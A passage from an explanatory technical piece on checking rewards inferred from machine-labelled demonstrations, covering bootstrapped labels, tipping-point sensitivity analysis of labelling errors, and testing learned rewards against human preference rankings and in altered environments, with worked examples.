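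Redrawing the labels leaves out the uncertainty from having few demonstrations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Bayesian IRL, which handles this by inferring a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one. A simpler method is to randomly sample evenings with replacement before drawing the labels. The confusion matrix is also uncertain. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) notes that economists usually have far fewer checked labels than machine-made ones, so any correction should allow for its own error.

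This step can't detect a bias that affects every draw. Suppose the patient demonstrator tries the door 100 times, pushing in about 20 of those attempts, and it opens 66 times. If the IDM trained on impatient people supplies the labels, about 95% of the redrawn sets will contain between 66 and 82 pushes, so she will seem to prefer pushing in practically all of them. Every set is drawn from probabilities that include the impatient people's habits, so drawing more sets only makes the wrong answer look more stable.

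If the researcher recalibrates the IDM on her own recorded actions, most sets contain between 12 and 28 pushes, and her preference for waiting is clear.

### 4. Skew the errors until the conclusion changes

The recorded sample may be small or unrepresentative, so the researcher should also test how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn the conclusion, which statisticians call a tipping-point analysis. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) uses this analysis for missing data, to find the assumptions under which an effect would change sign.

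For action labels, the researcher picks a confusion matrix with more errors in one direction, calculates how likely each true action is given its label, samples new actions from those probabilities and infers a new reward. The researcher repeats this with increasingly lopsided matrices until the inferred preference changes sign. The directions to try can come from the biases described earlier, such as errors towards the training policy's usual actions or towards doing nothing.

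A single choice between two actions doesn't need a simulation. If q is the share of labels that record the first action, the person is really indifferent when:

miss rate − false-alarm rate = 1 − 2q

In the labels for the woman with the pan, 44% of actions are scrubs, so she seems to prefer soaking. That conclusion is wrong if the miss rate for scrubs exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than 12 points. The IDM misses 20% of her scrubs and has no false alarms, so the difference is 20 points and the conclusion is wrong. For the door, 73.6% of the labels are pushes, which suggests a preference for pushing. That conclusion is wrong if the false-alarm rate exceeds the miss rate by more than about 47 points. The actual difference is 53.5 points, so it is wrong too.

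Knowing the tipping point can greatly reduce the amount of recording needed. If the IDM never mistakes a soak for a scrub, the researcher only needs to know whether the miss rate is above or below 12%. When the true rate is 20%, about 100 recorded scrubs give a margin of eight points, whereas measuring a 5% rate to within one point takes 1,825.

Comparisons between situations need matrices with different error rates in each. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) gives a quick bound for this. If the true rate is at least as high in the first situation as in the second, then:

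true ratio ≥ labelled ratio / the larger of the detection ratio and the false-alarm ratio

The detection ratio compares how often the labeller detects the action in each situation. The woman appeared to scrub 60% of the time by day and 42% at night, a ratio of 1.43. The IDM detected every scrub by day but only 70% at night, also a ratio of 1.43. With no false alarms, dividing the first ratio by the second gives a bound of 1, so the errors could explain the whole difference, and in this case they do.

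Some errors matter much more than others. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) identifies the smallest change that would threaten a conclusion, whether it consists mainly of false positives or false negatives, and which group those errors are in. Researchers can then check those cases first.

Repeating the analysis with a different labeller is also worthwhile. Baumann and colleagues found that by choosing among their language models and a few rewordings of the instructions, a dishonest researcher could reverse 68% of the real differences they tested. Researchers can guard against such selection by choosing the inverse dynamics model and its settings before seeing any inferred rewards, and by reporting every version they tried.

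### 5. Test the reward itself

Labels can pass all these checks and still lead to a bad reward, for instance because the learner has the wrong model of how people choose. The STARC distance can't be used to detect this because computing it requires the person's true reward, which nobody has. But a researcher can ask people which of two recordings they prefer and check whether the learned reward ranks them in the same order.

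Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the agreement with what they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, it is:

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The coefficient runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect match. In one example, a reward gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the reward matches people's preferences on the other five, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

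In a small gridworld, scores based on 12 trajectories were highly correlated with scores based on 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of rewards. The participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The "expert" ranking in that study came from the task's own score, so real people's rankings may be less consistent.

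The recordings used to test a reward should include bad behaviour. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three robot reward models with human evaluators. The models ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as people 72% to 77% of the time when the robot picked up and placed objects, but only 52% to 62% when it used tools, where guessing would score 50%. In one video, a robot told to lift a lid without hitting a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, and the predicted rewards kept rising. A common test would miss this error because it checks only whether rewards rise during an expert's video. These models didn't learn from inferred actions, but a reward fitted to successful kitchen videos could make the same mistake.

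Ranking trajectories takes less compute than training a new agent. Another reason to prefer it, according to *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), is that it tests the reward on all the trajectories, including mediocre ones. But a good ranking score isn't enough to trust a reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), rewards with over 99% accuracy on held-out comparisons sometimes still produced poor policies. This can happen when the behaviour that the reward scores highest is unlike anything in the comparisons.

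Researchers should also test the reward by training an agent on it in a changed environment. *BC-IRL* (2023) did this with a reaching task, training new policies from scratch on rewards learned in a different setting. Rewards from AIRL, an established method, worked less well the further the goals were from those in training. In the hardest setting, agents trained on BC-IRL's rewards succeeded more than twice as often as those trained on AIRL's.

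When an agent fails this test, the reward may be wrong or the agent may have trained badly. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, therefore examined learned rewards directly. In one maze, an agent was supposed to earn a point for covering a goal block. Their maps of which pixels affected the reward suggested that the learned reward instead gave a point whenever no goal was visible. They confirmed this by deleting the goal from the image, which produced a reward close to 1.

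Agents trained on that reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a new maze with two goals. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the maze contained an object that made the goals disappear. The researcher therefore has to change the environment in a way that would expose the suspected mistake. For the vegetarian whose stock cubes the IDM mislabelled, the researcher would have to offer the robot both kinds of stock, because a different kitchen with only vegetable stock wouldn't reveal the mistake.

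A well-chosen change can also be easy to test on the person. With the pan that comes clean by itself overnight, the woman would still scrub on 80% of evenings if she likes scrubbing, but on about 35% if she only wants a clean pan. If someone records what she does for twenty evenings, the record would show which is true, with about a 2% chance of error.
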